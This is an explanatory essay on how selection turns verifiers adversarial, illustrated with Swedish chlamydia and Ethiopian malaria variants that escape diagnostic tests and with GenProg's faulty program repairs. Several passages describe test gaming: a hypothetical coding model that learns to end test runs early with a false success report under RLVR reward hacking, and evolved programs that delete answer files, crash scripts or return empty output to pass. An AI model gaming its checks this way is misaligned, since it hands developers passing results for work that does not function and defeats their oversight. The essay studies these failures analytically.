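# Why selection and training turn a verifier's use adversarial without anyone intending it

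## What a verifier is, and what makes its use adversarial

A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output. Examples include software test suites, proof checkers, medical diagnostic tests, public benchmarks, and the scoring models that AI companies use in training. People build verifiers because checking work often takes much less effort than producing it, and a good verifier lets them rely on work that nobody has time to check by hand.

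Nearly all verifiers make mistakes, and how much a mistake matters depends on what happens after the verdict. If a verifier only sorts work that would have arrived anyway, rare mistakes stay rare. But if people copy whatever passed or train a system on it, the verdicts influence what work comes next, and the kind of work that the verifier wrongly passes can go from rare to usual without anyone intending it.

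### Verifiers and their errors

Research on language models supplies the most exact vocabulary. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a proposed solution and estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, whether the solution is right. They want it to have completeness, which means accepting the correct solutions a helpful system produces, and soundness, which means rejecting every incorrect solution, even from a system of the same kind that was rewarded in training for fooling the verifier.

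A wrong acceptance is a failure of soundness, in which the verifier passes an output that fails the real goal. Machine-learning papers call this a false positive. The real goal is whatever the verifier's owner originally wanted, and people sometimes have to decide what that was. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning. The verifier is right to pass it if the owner only needs the answer, but passing it is a wrong acceptance if the owner wanted valid reasoning.

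The same survey separates random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error may depend on whether the output is right or wrong, but not on anything else about it. A systematic error depends on some other property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. A blind spot is a systematic error in which the verifier regularly accepts a certain kind of wrong output. For example, Gupta and Joshi describe a setup for marking mathematics that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, so it accepts 12,346 every time the correct answer is 12,345.

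A spell-checker illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose it checks each word against a dictionary but doesn't check grammar. It underlines "fomr" but accepts "form" even where the writer meant "from", so its blind spot is typing mistakes that produce another word. Suppose also that its makers tested it on a thousand pages of everyday typing and it caught nineteen of every twenty mistakes. Those pages are its validation sample, the ordinary inputs on which someone measures a verifier's accuracy before using it.

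Now suppose a careful writer fixes every word that the spell-checker underlines. The only mistakes left are ones it does not catch, so its success rate on them is zero, even though the program has not changed since its makers measured a rate of nineteen in twenty. This does little harm, because there are no more uncaught mistakes than before. But suppose a phone keyboard learns its word suggestions from messages that passed the spell-checker. "Form" typed for "from" gets into what the keyboard learns from, while "fomr" does not, and mistakes of the first kind can start to spread. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours outputs that the verifier accepts, whether by selection, search or training. The careful writer applies a little of it once, whereas the keyboard applies it again with every update.

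### Random faults, intelligent opponents, and selection

A verifier can come under attack even when nobody intends to attack it. A developer who uses a test suite to get working programs, unlike a hacker or a cheating student, has no wish to fool it. Even so, the developer can't safely assume that the accuracy measured on ordinary inputs will still hold.

Gupta and Joshi argue that a verifier is a program, or sometimes another model, with failure modes of its own. They are replying to an earlier survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal present reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as all but eliminating reward hacking, because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. RLVR means training a language model with rewards given by an automatic verifier, and reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the real goal stalls or suffers.

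Engineers have two standard assumptions about where failures come from, and *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham's 1995 paper on cryptographic protocols, names both. Murphy's computer is the everyday one, where things go wrong by accident. Satan's computer is a network controlled by an enemy, and its answers can be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Cryptographic protocols are hard to get right even though they consist of only about two to five messages. One published protocol had a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years. Another, which Needham helped design, went seventeen years before someone pointed out that a third party between the two sides could impersonate one to the other.

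One of their cases is a verifier that didn't check whether a PIN belonged to the account being used. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work at night, when its mainframes were busy with other processing, so it wrote each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip. The machine compared that PIN with the one the customer typed, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and took the other person's money. Scratches and magnets often damage cards, but they would almost never turn one valid account number into another and leave the rest of the strip intact. The change took a person who understood the system, and he then taught the trick to other thieves. The fraud led to at least two criminal trials.

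*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the difference between random and adversarial inputs with rough numbers. A system receives one kilobyte of input at a time, so there are about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. If the inputs have no connection with whether they cause misbehaviour, the system will not meet a bad one before the end of the universe, even at a billion inputs a second. An opponent who understands the system may find one quickly. The dialogue's security expert says, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." The engineering is hard because something systematically favours the bad inputs, whether or not that something is a mind.

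Selection fits neither the assumption of random faults nor that of an intelligent adversary. Random faults occur at a steady rate whatever the verifier did last time, so last month's measurement is a fair guide to next month. Under selection it stops being a fair guide, because each verdict changes what the verifier is given next. Unlike an intelligent adversary, though, selection has no plan and no model of the verifier, so it could never pick out one input in 10^2,300 by insight. Some variation must first land in the verifier's blind spot by accident, and selection then keeps and copies it. Errors under selection therefore begin at the rate of random faults but can become as common as if somebody had arranged them.

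### Goodhart's law

The general observation is older than any of these systems and is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The essay adds that this wording cannot be quite right, since some measures evidently remain useful as targets. It points out that Goodhart himself was an adviser on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting.

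*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. This definition fits verifiers closely. Only one of the four kinds the paper distinguishes involves a second agent with its own goals. The simplest kind needs only a cut-off, because selecting the cases that score above a threshold on an imperfect measure keeps those with lucky errors along with those that deserved their score.

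An auction can select for overestimates even when every bidder is honest. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* imagines an item worth $10 to every bidder, where each bidder's estimate is unbiased, as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low. The winner has probably guessed too high, because higher estimates lead to higher bids. The article draws the same conclusion about any strong pursuit of a proxy, which will tend to end up where the proxy errs upwards even if nobody intends to undermine the real goal.

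### The arithmetic of selection

How fast this goes takes only a little algebra. Suppose that a system writes programs for a long stream of small tasks and a test suite accepts or rejects each program. After every round the developers throw away the failures and train the system to work the way the successes worked. Say that one way of working accounts for a share $p$ of the output and has a chance $v$ of acceptance. Then a fraction $p \times v$ of all the programs both came from that way of working and passed. Dividing by the overall pass rate, $V$, gives its share among the survivors, which is its share of the next round's output:

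$$p_{\text{next}} = p \times \frac{v}{V}$$

The same $V$ applies to every way of working, so it cancels when we compare one with another. After $t$ rounds, each share is proportional to

$$(\text{starting share}) \times v^t$$

Population geneticists use the same rule with fitness in place of $v$, and it appears in two recent analyses of machine learning. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators whose users see several versions of a picture and keep the one they like. If developers train the next generator on the pictures users kept, the share of each kind of picture changes by a factor that depends on how much users liked it, divided by the average over all pictures. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds a continuous version of the rule in GRPO, a common RLVR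 training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Types of answer that do better than average become more common, and the others become rarer.

Suppose the test suite in this example has a blind spot. Once in 10,000 programs, the system takes a shortcut by writing code that does nothing useful but ends the test run early with a report of success, so it always passes. The other 9,999 programs are honest attempts, half of which work. Even if the test suite judges every honest attempt correctly, only half of them pass, so the shortcut doubles in frequency relative to honest attempts each round.

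| Rounds of selection | Shortcut's share of output | Programs that pass | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| 13 | 45.0% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 14 | 62.1% | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| 20 | 99.1% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The change is hardly noticeable in the first five rounds. After fourteen rounds, most programs use the shortcut, and more than three quarters of the programs that pass do not work. A developer watching only the pass rate would see it rise from 50% to 81% and would probably be pleased.

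The developers would probably have missed this even if they had checked 1,000 ordinary outputs by hand before the first round. The chance that a sample of that size contains no instance of the shortcut is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. In that case they would have correctly found that the test suite made no errors on that sample. For a 95% chance of seeing the shortcut even once, they would have needed to check about 30,000 outputs, and someone would still have had to notice one odd program among them and take it seriously.

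This weakness also appears outside toy examples. Almost all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey come from fixed sets of outputs, but the outputs a verifier checks during training keep changing. In one study they cite, a verifier rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak generator but only 17% when the generator was stronger. They conclude that audits on fixed samples may understate how often a model in training encounters wrong acceptances it can exploit, and add that nobody has yet measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

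### When the shortcut gains nothing

Under the formula, a blind spot is dangerous only to the extent that it makes a shortcut more likely to pass than real work. If real work also passes every time, the two have the same $v$, the ratio between them never changes, and the shortcut stays at 1 in 10,000 however many rounds are run. Ferbach and colleagues prove a matching result for their image generators. They show that kinds of output that tie for the highest reward keep their starting proportions relative to each other, while everything with a lower reward shrinks toward zero.

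Between these extremes, the shortcut spreads faster when the gap between its pass rate and that of real work is larger. With the same starting share, it needs 917 rounds to reach a majority if real work passes 99% of the time, 88 rounds if real work passes 90%, and four if it passes 10%. The risk is therefore greater on hard tasks, and rejecting good work adds to it. A test suite that rejects correct programs for trivial reasons lowers the $v$ of real work, which gives the shortcut a larger advantage even though the blind spot is no wider.

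Random wrong acceptances behave differently. Rad and colleagues classify each answer as good or bad and give every bad answer the same chance of being accepted. In their model, the share of bad answers falls towards zero as long as good answers pass more often than bad ones. Noise slows this process but doesn't change the outcome. The test suite in the example has no such noise and does far worse, for two reasons. First, one kind of bad program passes every time. Second, training copies ways of working, which have to be usable on new tasks. An honest way of working produces failures as well as successes, and each rejected honest attempt counts against the habit that also produced the good programs.

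The fourteen rounds should not be taken as a forecast for any real system. The calculation assumes that each round builds only on what passed. Ferbach and colleagues show that mixing some original data back in at every round keeps the drift within bounds. They also show that when users choose among four pictures, for example, no kind of picture can more than quadruple its share in one round. In Rad and colleagues' equations for gradient training with two types, a rare type's share changes at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that share, so the early stages are far slower than plain doubling. A way of working that starts with a share of exactly zero also stays at zero unless mutation, random exploration or someone's new idea introduces it. The direction of change still carries over to real systems, where selection favours a wrong way of working if it occurs at all and passes more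 often than the right one.

### Cooperative and adversarial use

These results suggest classifying uses of a verifier by what has happened to the inputs, regardless of anyone's motives. A use is cooperative if the verifier's verdicts have had little or no influence on which inputs reach it, and adversarial if selection or training has pushed the inputs towards acceptance. The hand check of 1,000 ordinary programs was cooperative. By the fourteenth round, the same developers were using the same test suite adversarially, though their intentions were still honest. The thief's use of the cash machine also counts as adversarial, as it should, although he found the blind spot by reasoning and the training loop found it by chance.

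The definitions leave many cases in between, since "little influence" is a matter of degree. Someone who runs a test suite twice and fixes a bug in between has let the verdicts influence the inputs, but it would be silly to class that with twenty rounds of training as an attack. Perfect soundness is out of reach for a neural network, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for a low rate of wrong acceptances on adversarial inputs "produced through limited amounts of optimization". That limit is also a matter of degree, so the claim "this verifier is 99% accurate" is incomplete unless it includes how much the inputs were optimised.

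"Adversarial" may also seem the wrong word for a process that contains no adversary. Seven cases test both the word and the definitions. The first is a bacterium that spread because a diagnostic test missed it, a case with no software and nobody trying to pass a test.

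## A bacterium that spread because a test missed it

Chlamydia is a sexually transmitted infection that can lead to infertility if untreated. Swedish clinics test for it and treat it free of charge, and they must trace the partners of people who test positive. In 2006, laboratory staff in Halland, a county on the west coast, noticed that recorded chlamydia cases had fallen by 25% for no obvious reason. They had fallen because two of the country's three main tests could not detect one strain, which had been spreading for several years, largely because those tests missed it.

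### The missing stretch of DNA

The three main tests came from Abbott, Roche and Becton Dickinson. Each copies a chosen piece of the bacterium's DNA, called the target, until there is enough to measure. Copying can only start where a primer, a short piece of synthetic DNA, attaches to a matching sequence. If that sequence is missing, no copying happens and the laboratory reports a negative result, as it would for someone with no infection.

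Abbott and Roche had both targeted the plasmid, a small ring of about 7,500 DNA bases that the bacterium carries alongside its chromosome. This was sensible because the plasmid is more stable than the chromosome, a bacterium can hold up to ten copies of it, and strains without it are exceedingly rare (Seth-Smith, Harris and colleagues, 2009, *Co-evolution of genomes and plasmids within Chlamydia trachomatis*). But the two companies had picked the same region, and one strain had lost 377 bases from it, including a site where a primer attaches. The loss disabled a gene that the bacterium could apparently do without, perhaps because a similar gene sits elsewhere on the plasmid. Becton Dickinson's test used a different part of the plasmid and detected the strain normally.

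Halland found the strain by running its samples through a second test that targeted a gene on the chromosome. Thirteen percent of the samples were positive only on the second test, according to the review article *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology*.

Clinics use a chlamydia test to verify that a person is not infected. They send people who test negative home as healthy and give antibiotics to those who test positive. Doctors call a missed infection a false negative, but for a verifier of health it is a wrong acceptance, or a false positive in machine-learning terms. Both tests missed infections with the new strain. An accuracy figure could have included this error only if someone had measured it on samples that contained the strain.

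### How the strain spread

Clinics in Halland gave carriers of ordinary strains antibiotics and contacted their partners. Carriers of the variant tested negative, so they stayed infected and could pass it on. Because the clinics were treating only the other strains, the variant could gain on them without being more infectious.

Not every county used the same tests, so Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) could compare counties in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*. They calculated the percentage of all chlamydia tests that were positive in the first half of each year, before laboratories began to react to the discovery.

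| Test used in the county | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Nobody had assigned the tests to counties at random, but the two groups started at almost the same level, which makes them easier to compare. Clinics missed an estimated 8,000 cases in 2006, so anyone who saw only the first row would have wrongly concluded that chlamydia was declining.

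Herrmann and colleagues then tested samples from twelve counties using methods that could identify the variant. In the eight counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests, it accounted for 20% to 64% of chlamydia cases. The share was highest, at 64%, in Dalarna county, where it reached 78% in some localities. In the four counties that had used Becton Dickinson's test, the variant accounted for 7% to 19% of cases.

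Even 7% is a lot for a strain that the local test gave no advantage. People in those counties had presumably caught it, directly or through others, from places where clinics were missing it. The variant was more common there among patients at youth clinics (19%) and venereal disease clinics (15%) than among those at antenatal clinics and general practices (8%), perhaps because the first two groups change partners more often. By the time of the study, the variant was prevalent across Sweden whichever test a county used, so even counties with a good verifier had to deal with infections that their neighbours' verifiers had missed.

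The comparison leaves open whether the variant was also a fitter bacterium. Herrmann and colleagues raised this possibility because 64% seemed too high to be explained by missed diagnoses alone. The variant belongs to a common genetic type, E, and all strains of that type usually make up only about 40% of cases among heterosexuals. Unemo and Clarke (2011) review the later research in *The Swedish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* and report that laboratory work found no difference in fitness between the variant and ordinary strains. They attribute its rapid spread to the missed diagnoses, combined with its arrival in a group of people who passed infections on frequently. This explains why Dalarna could end up with so much more of it than other counties that used the same tests.

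The variant took years to become noticeable. The laboratory in Örebro county had used both Roche's test and cell culture, an older method that grows the bacterium itself and so does not depend on a DNA target. In *Emergence of the new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis*, Jurstrand, Olcén and colleagues (2010) reviewed the records and found that, from 2002 onwards, the proportion of positive results fell every year with Roche's test and rose every year with cell culture. They concluded that the variant was in the county before 2002. The two sets of results had been diverging for about four years before the alarm in Halland, although the gap may have been too small to notice at first.

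### After the laboratories changed their tests

Some counties changed their tests in late 2006. Reported cases rose from 32,555 that year to 47,099 in 2007. *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*, a study of patients at a Stockholm clinic, describes the rise as a catch-up effect. In 2008, Abbott and Roche released redesigned tests that could each detect the variant through a second target.

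The variant then declined. Dahlberg, Hadad and colleagues (2017), in *Ten years transmission of the new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis in Sweden*, analysed 5,101 positive samples from four counties. Between 2007 and 2015, the variant's share fell from 56% to 6.5% in the two counties that had used Roche's tests, and from 19% to 5.2% in the two that had used Becton Dickinson's. Rates of ectopic pregnancy and pelvic inflammatory disease were higher on average in the counties whose tests had missed the variant, but the researchers judged that the missed diagnoses had only a marginal effect on such complications.

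The decline supports the view that the tests had been driving the spread, but it was larger than that view predicts. If the variant was as fit as other strains, the selection formula implies that its share should have stopped growing once every test could detect it, and stayed roughly level after that. Its share instead fell by almost nine tenths in one pair of counties, and also fell steeply in the pair whose test had never missed it. Something else was probably reducing it. The variant was scarce outside Sweden, so infections caught abroad would have diluted it. Once clinics could detect the variant, their contact tracing also reached the groups in which it had built up. The variant may also have had a biological disadvantage too slight to show in the laboratory. The county figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

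A similar failure came to light in Finland in 2019, at an earlier stage. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* (Rantakokko-Jalava, Hokynar and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient in Turku whose partner had chlamydia. The patient tested negative twice in January on Hologic's Aptima Combo 2 test. In February, a swab was negative again, but a urine sample from the same day was clearly positive on a broader panel of tests for sexually transmitted infections. A trainee microbiologist noticed the mismatch. *Validation of an Aptima-format Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* later confirmed that a single-base change in the strain caused the false negatives. When laboratories used a test with a different target, they found 6% to 10% more positives.

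A fall in positive tests had been the warning sign in Halland, but in Turku the percentage of positive tests had not fallen. Missing one case in ten hardly changes a total that already fluctuates. The strain was detected only when the same patient was given a second test with a different target. By then it had already spread. *The 'Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis' escaping detection* reports that it was widespread in Norway that summer, along with two other mutations that the same test missed. It was still rare in Örebro, where Unemo, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection*, found that it had caused the test to miss only 2 of 158 cases.

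### Malaria parasites that rapid tests miss

Malaria is a larger example, with more direct genetic evidence of selection. The parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* causes most malaria deaths in Ethiopia. Health workers often diagnose it with a rapid test, a strip that shows a line if a drop of blood contains a protein called HRP2, which the parasite makes from the gene *pfhrp2*. The strip's antibodies also bind to HRP3, a similar protein made from the gene *pfhrp3*, so a parasite escapes detection most reliably if it has lost both genes.

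Ethiopia introduced rapid malaria tests in 2004. Its policy requires health workers to confirm malaria with a microscope or a rapid test before they treat it, and in most places a test based on HRP2 is the only one they have. Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, surveyed 12,572 people who came to 108 health facilities with symptoms of malaria in 2017 and 2018. Everyone took two rapid tests. Both had a line for HRP2, and one also had a line for a different falciparum protein. The researchers treated a sample as suspect if only that last line appeared, and they checked a selection of these samples for the missing genes.

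Tests based on HRP2 would miss an estimated 9.7% of falciparum cases because of *pfhrp2* deletions. The estimate was 14.9% in the northern region of Tigray, 11.5% in Amhara and 1.1% in Gambella. The World Health Organization advises countries to change tests when the figure exceeds 5%.

Feleke and colleagues also looked for traces of selection in the DNA next to the missing genes. Parasites exchange stretches of DNA when they reproduce, so over many generations an old mutation ends up beside many different sequences. If a mutation has spread quickly and recently, its carriers still share the neighbouring DNA of the parasite in which it first occurred. Two parasites without *pfhrp2* still had about a 97% chance of matching at the far end of the 28,000 bases examined, while the match between parasites that had the gene broke down within a short distance. All the parasites without *pfhrp2* had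 also lost the same section of chromosome, which points to a single origin.

By contrast, the DNA around the *pfhrp3* deletions varied so much that these deletions must be old, have arisen many times, or both. Feleke and colleagues propose that parasites without *pfhrp3* became common first, for reasons that had little to do with testing. The policy of treating only people who test positive then strongly favoured any of these parasites that also lost *pfhrp2*.

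This pattern is good evidence that something selected for the *pfhrp2* deletion, but not of what. Rapid tests don't easily explain the deletion in South America, where parasites without these genes are very common but health workers have never commonly used the tests to decide on treatment. Feleke and colleagues list several other advantages the parasites might have. They may cause milder illness, so that fewer people seek treatment, or they may spread more easily through mosquitoes. Selection may also have acted on neighbouring genes lost in the same deletion. The argument that testing drove selection in Ethiopia rests on the DNA evidence and a treatment policy that would be expected to have this effect. A single survey could not follow the change over time.

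### What was there before the tests

Older blood samples provide a partial check. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* (Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) analysed infections from before rapid tests were widely used. Of 74 usable samples, 2 lacked both genes, 21 lacked only *pfhrp3*, and none lacked only *pfhrp2*.

So widespread testing did not create these parasites. Selection could still have favored them, since it can only multiply variants that already exist. The same distinction between creating errors and amplifying them comes up when developers train language models against flawed verifiers. The 21 samples matter as much as the two. A parasite that loses *pfhrp2* but keeps *pfhrp3* may still test positive, because the test's antibodies also bind to HRP3. In 2009 more than a quarter of the sampled parasites had already lost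 *pfhrp3*, so losing *pfhrp2* too was enough for the test to miss them.

The study is weaker evidence that the share has risen. With two cases in 74, the true figure in 2009 could have been from well under 1% to about 9%, which is close to the later survey's 9.7%. The samples also came from the east and southwest of the country, while most of the later survey took place in the north. Ethiopia had introduced its first rapid tests five years earlier, so the 2009 samples don't quite predate testing. The identical DNA around the *pfhrp2* deletion is better evidence of a recent spread than a comparison of these two percentages.

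Newer figures are higher. Mekonen, Dugassa and colleagues (2024), in *Widespread pfhrp2/3 deletions and HRP2-based false-negative results in southern Ethiopia*, examined 249 infections from 2022. The main part of *pfhrp2* was missing in 27.3% of them, the main part of *pfhrp3* in 30.5%, and both in 13.2%. The rapid test detected 76.5% of infections. The paper's headline figure of 57.8% is the sum of the first two percentages, so it appears to double-count infections that lacked both genes. It also includes infections that lacked only *pfhrp3*, which the test should usually still detect.

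The most extreme result comes from the southwestern town of Mizan Aman, where the rapid test missed 26 of 29 falciparum infections in October 2022. *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection* (Nikulkova, Kessler and colleagues, 2026) reports that both genes were missing in 20 of the 22 samples whose DNA was good enough to judge. But all the patients came from one town over three days, and many of the missed infections also had few parasites in the blood, which can cause a negative result even when the genes are intact. The three surveys used different methods in different places, so they cannot show how fast the deletions are spreading, but they suggest that the problem is well above the 5% threshold in several parts of Ethiopia. In 2022 the country moved to tests that do not rely on HRP2, as Eritrea and Djibouti have also done,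 although reliable alternatives are scarce.

### Measuring a population and treating by test result

A test's error about a strain helps that strain spread only when someone acts on the result in a way that affects which infections survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chlamydia infection leads to 1.2 new ones if nobody treats it, and that testing and treatment reduce this to 1.0 for ordinary strains. Clinics never detect the variant, so its rate stays at 1.2. If it starts as one infection in 1,000, it makes up about 4% of infections after 20 rounds of transmission, 19% after 30 and half after 38.

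Now suppose researchers give the same test to the same people, but only to count infections, and nobody gets treatment. Each infection of either strain leads to 1.2 new ones, so the variant stays at one in 1,000 infections, and the survey misses the same 0.1 percent of infections in its first year and ten years later. The variant would also gain no advantage from being missed by the test if doctors ignored the results and gave everyone antibiotics.

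Sweden's national statistics came from the same tests that decided who got treatment, so the error in the statistics grew as the variant spread. The Ethiopian survey by Feleke and colleagues used tests based on HRP2, but everyone who was positive on any line received treatment, including people whose parasites produced no HRP2. The survey could therefore measure the infections that HRP2 tests miss without giving those parasites an advantage.

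A survey can be inaccurate because of selection that happened elsewhere, even if it exerts none itself. Researchers who used an Abbott or Roche test in Dalarna at the end of 2006, only to count infections, would have missed about 64% of them. Years of results from the same tests in clinics would have influenced which strains were circulating, though the survey's own results would not. By the definition based on what has happened to the inputs, their use of the test would have been adversarial from the first sample.

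## Random program edits selected by a test suite

Programmers check their changes with a test suite, a collection of tests that each run the program on an input and compare the result with the right answer. GenProg, a research system for repairing bugs, uses a test suite as the verifier in an artificial version of evolution. It changes a faulty program at random, runs the tests, and breeds new versions from those that pass the most. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs. In 2015, a group at MIT re-examined the repairs and found correct ones for only two of the bugs.

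### How GenProg works

GenProg needs the faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. A candidate patch is a list of edits. Each edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program, or replaces a statement with such a copy. GenProg chooses among these three kinds of edit at random, with equal probability. It targets statements that run during the failing tests, and gives ten times as much weight to those that no passing test runs.

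In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues started each search by the repair tool GenProg with 40 random patches. To save time, GenProg first tries a patch on the failing tests and a random sample of the others. It scores the patch by how many tests it passes, counting the originally failing tests double. Patches with high scores are more likely to become parents. GenProg pools the edits of two parents, drops each edit with a probability of one half, and then makes one more random change. If a patch gets a top score on the sample, GenProg runs the full test suite on it. The search ends when a patch passes every test, or after ten generations or 12 hours.

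The 105 bugs came from eight open-source programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. All were important enough that developers had already fixed them by hand. Le Goues and colleagues ran ten searches per bug on rented computers and reported repairs for 55 of them, at an average cost of $7.32 each. They compared two of the patches closely with the developers' own and found that both did the same job. They had not inspected all the others, and they wrote that developers would have to check any patch before using it. The figure of 55 out of 105 still appears on the project's web page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*.

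### Patches that passed and patches that were correct

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) took the 414 patches that GenProg had produced for those 55 bugs. They applied each patch, reran the program on the test inputs, and compared its output with the correct output. They then checked whether each patch that passed fixed the bug. For each one that did not, they had a test that exposed the fault.

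| | Patches | Bugs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Gave correct output on all the test inputs | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

GenProg accepted the other 304 patches only because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For libtiff, a library for handling image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the program's exit code, which is zero when the program reports no error, and did not check the image. GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that gave wrong output on at least one test input.

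Php is a programming language whose developers had written their test script in php itself. GenProg ran that script on the newly patched version of php, so a patch could affect the verifier as well as the program under test. If the patch made the script crash, or made it stop early with an exit code of zero, GenProg recorded a pass.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a similar experiment. A scoring program compared the output of evolved programs with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran, and without those files the scoring program gave full marks to it and all the others.

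Even with the scripts repaired, 110 patches would still have passed the tests, and 105 of them were wrong. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 were each equivalent to a single change that removed functionality, such as deleting a block of code or making a function return early. A few bugs can be fixed that way, but usually the patch removed something the program needed.

A patch that deletes a buggy feature passes the test suite when only one test uses the feature, because the deletion removes the bug and no other test fails. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for numbers too large for the program to store. Patches that removed the check made the program pass more tests, but they reopened a security hole that would let a remote attacker run code of their choice. Other patches also increased the number of tests passed but left programs unable to do standard jobs such as decompressing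 files.

To see how much of GenProg's success came from deletion, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can do little except delete code. It removes statements, forces a branch to always go one way, or inserts an early return. On the same 105 bugs, with the scripts repaired, Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

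Evolution may have contributed very little to GenProg's repairs. For most of the bugs, the unrepaired program failed only one test, so there was no partial success to breed from. RSRepair, a similar system that tries random patches without breeding from the best, reportedly needed fewer attempts than GenProg. Of RSRepair's 44 patches that passed the tests, 37 amounted to deletions. The chlamydia variant needed years of repeated selection to become common, whereas deletions made up a third of all random edits from the start. A single round of selection was enough, in which the system tried up to a few thousand patches and kept one that passed.

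### Why the same tests worked for people

The developers of these programs used test suites like these, apparently without losing many features. Part of the reason is that programmers write correct patches far more often than random editing produces them. Suppose a programmer's patches are correct 80% of the time, while random editing produces a correct patch once in 2,000 tries. Suppose also that each source supplies 10,000 patches to a test suite that accepts every correct patch and one in 100 wrong ones.

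| Source of patches | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 8,000 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Random edits | 5 | about 100 | about 5% |

These numbers are invented, and chosen so that the last row is close to the real count of 5 correct patches in 110. The test suite makes errors at the same rate in both rows. A programmer's patch that passes is almost certainly right, mostly because it was probably right before it was tested. The tests only have to catch occasional mistakes. With random edits, the tests alone have to separate right patches from wrong ones, and an error rate of one in 100 is far too high for that.

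Programmers' patches and random edits also fail in different ways. A programmer who repairs an image library knows that it should still open images, even if no test checks this. Test writers rely on this knowledge, usually without noticing, and concentrate on things a competent person might get wrong. Random edits have no aim, so they reliably meet a requirement only if a test checks it. Qi and colleagues conclude that a weak test suite may suit human developers, who understand the program and want a correct patch, but doesn't suit a system that generates patches automatically.

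Lehman and colleagues describe a case at MIT Lincoln Labs, where researchers tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a patch that made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. The tests didn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Few people would think to write that requirement down, because anyone asked to sort a list would take it for granted. The organisers chose this anecdote and 31 others from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The 104 deletions are better evidence of frequency because they come from a complete set of results.

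Le Goues and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 human-written fixes to operating systems, of which between 14% and 24% were wrong. That is much better than 105 wrong out of 110, but the bugs and the method of judging were different. The developers' own fixes for the 105 bugs can't be used for a fairer comparison, because Le Goues and colleagues found those bugs by looking for changes after which a failing test passed, so the developers' fixes were certain to pass those tests.

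### Judging patches with a second test suite

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) directly compares GenProg with beginner programmers. It uses 998 faulty programs that students submitted in an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. The six assignments were small, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

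Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the written requirements. The other exercised every branch of a correct solution, and software generated most of it from that solution. Smith and colleagues let GenProg search for patches using the instructor's tests, then judged those patches with the generated tests. The first use was adversarial in the sense defined earlier, because the instructor's tests decided which patches survived, and every surviving patch passed all of them. The second was cooperative because the generated tests played no part in choosing the patches.

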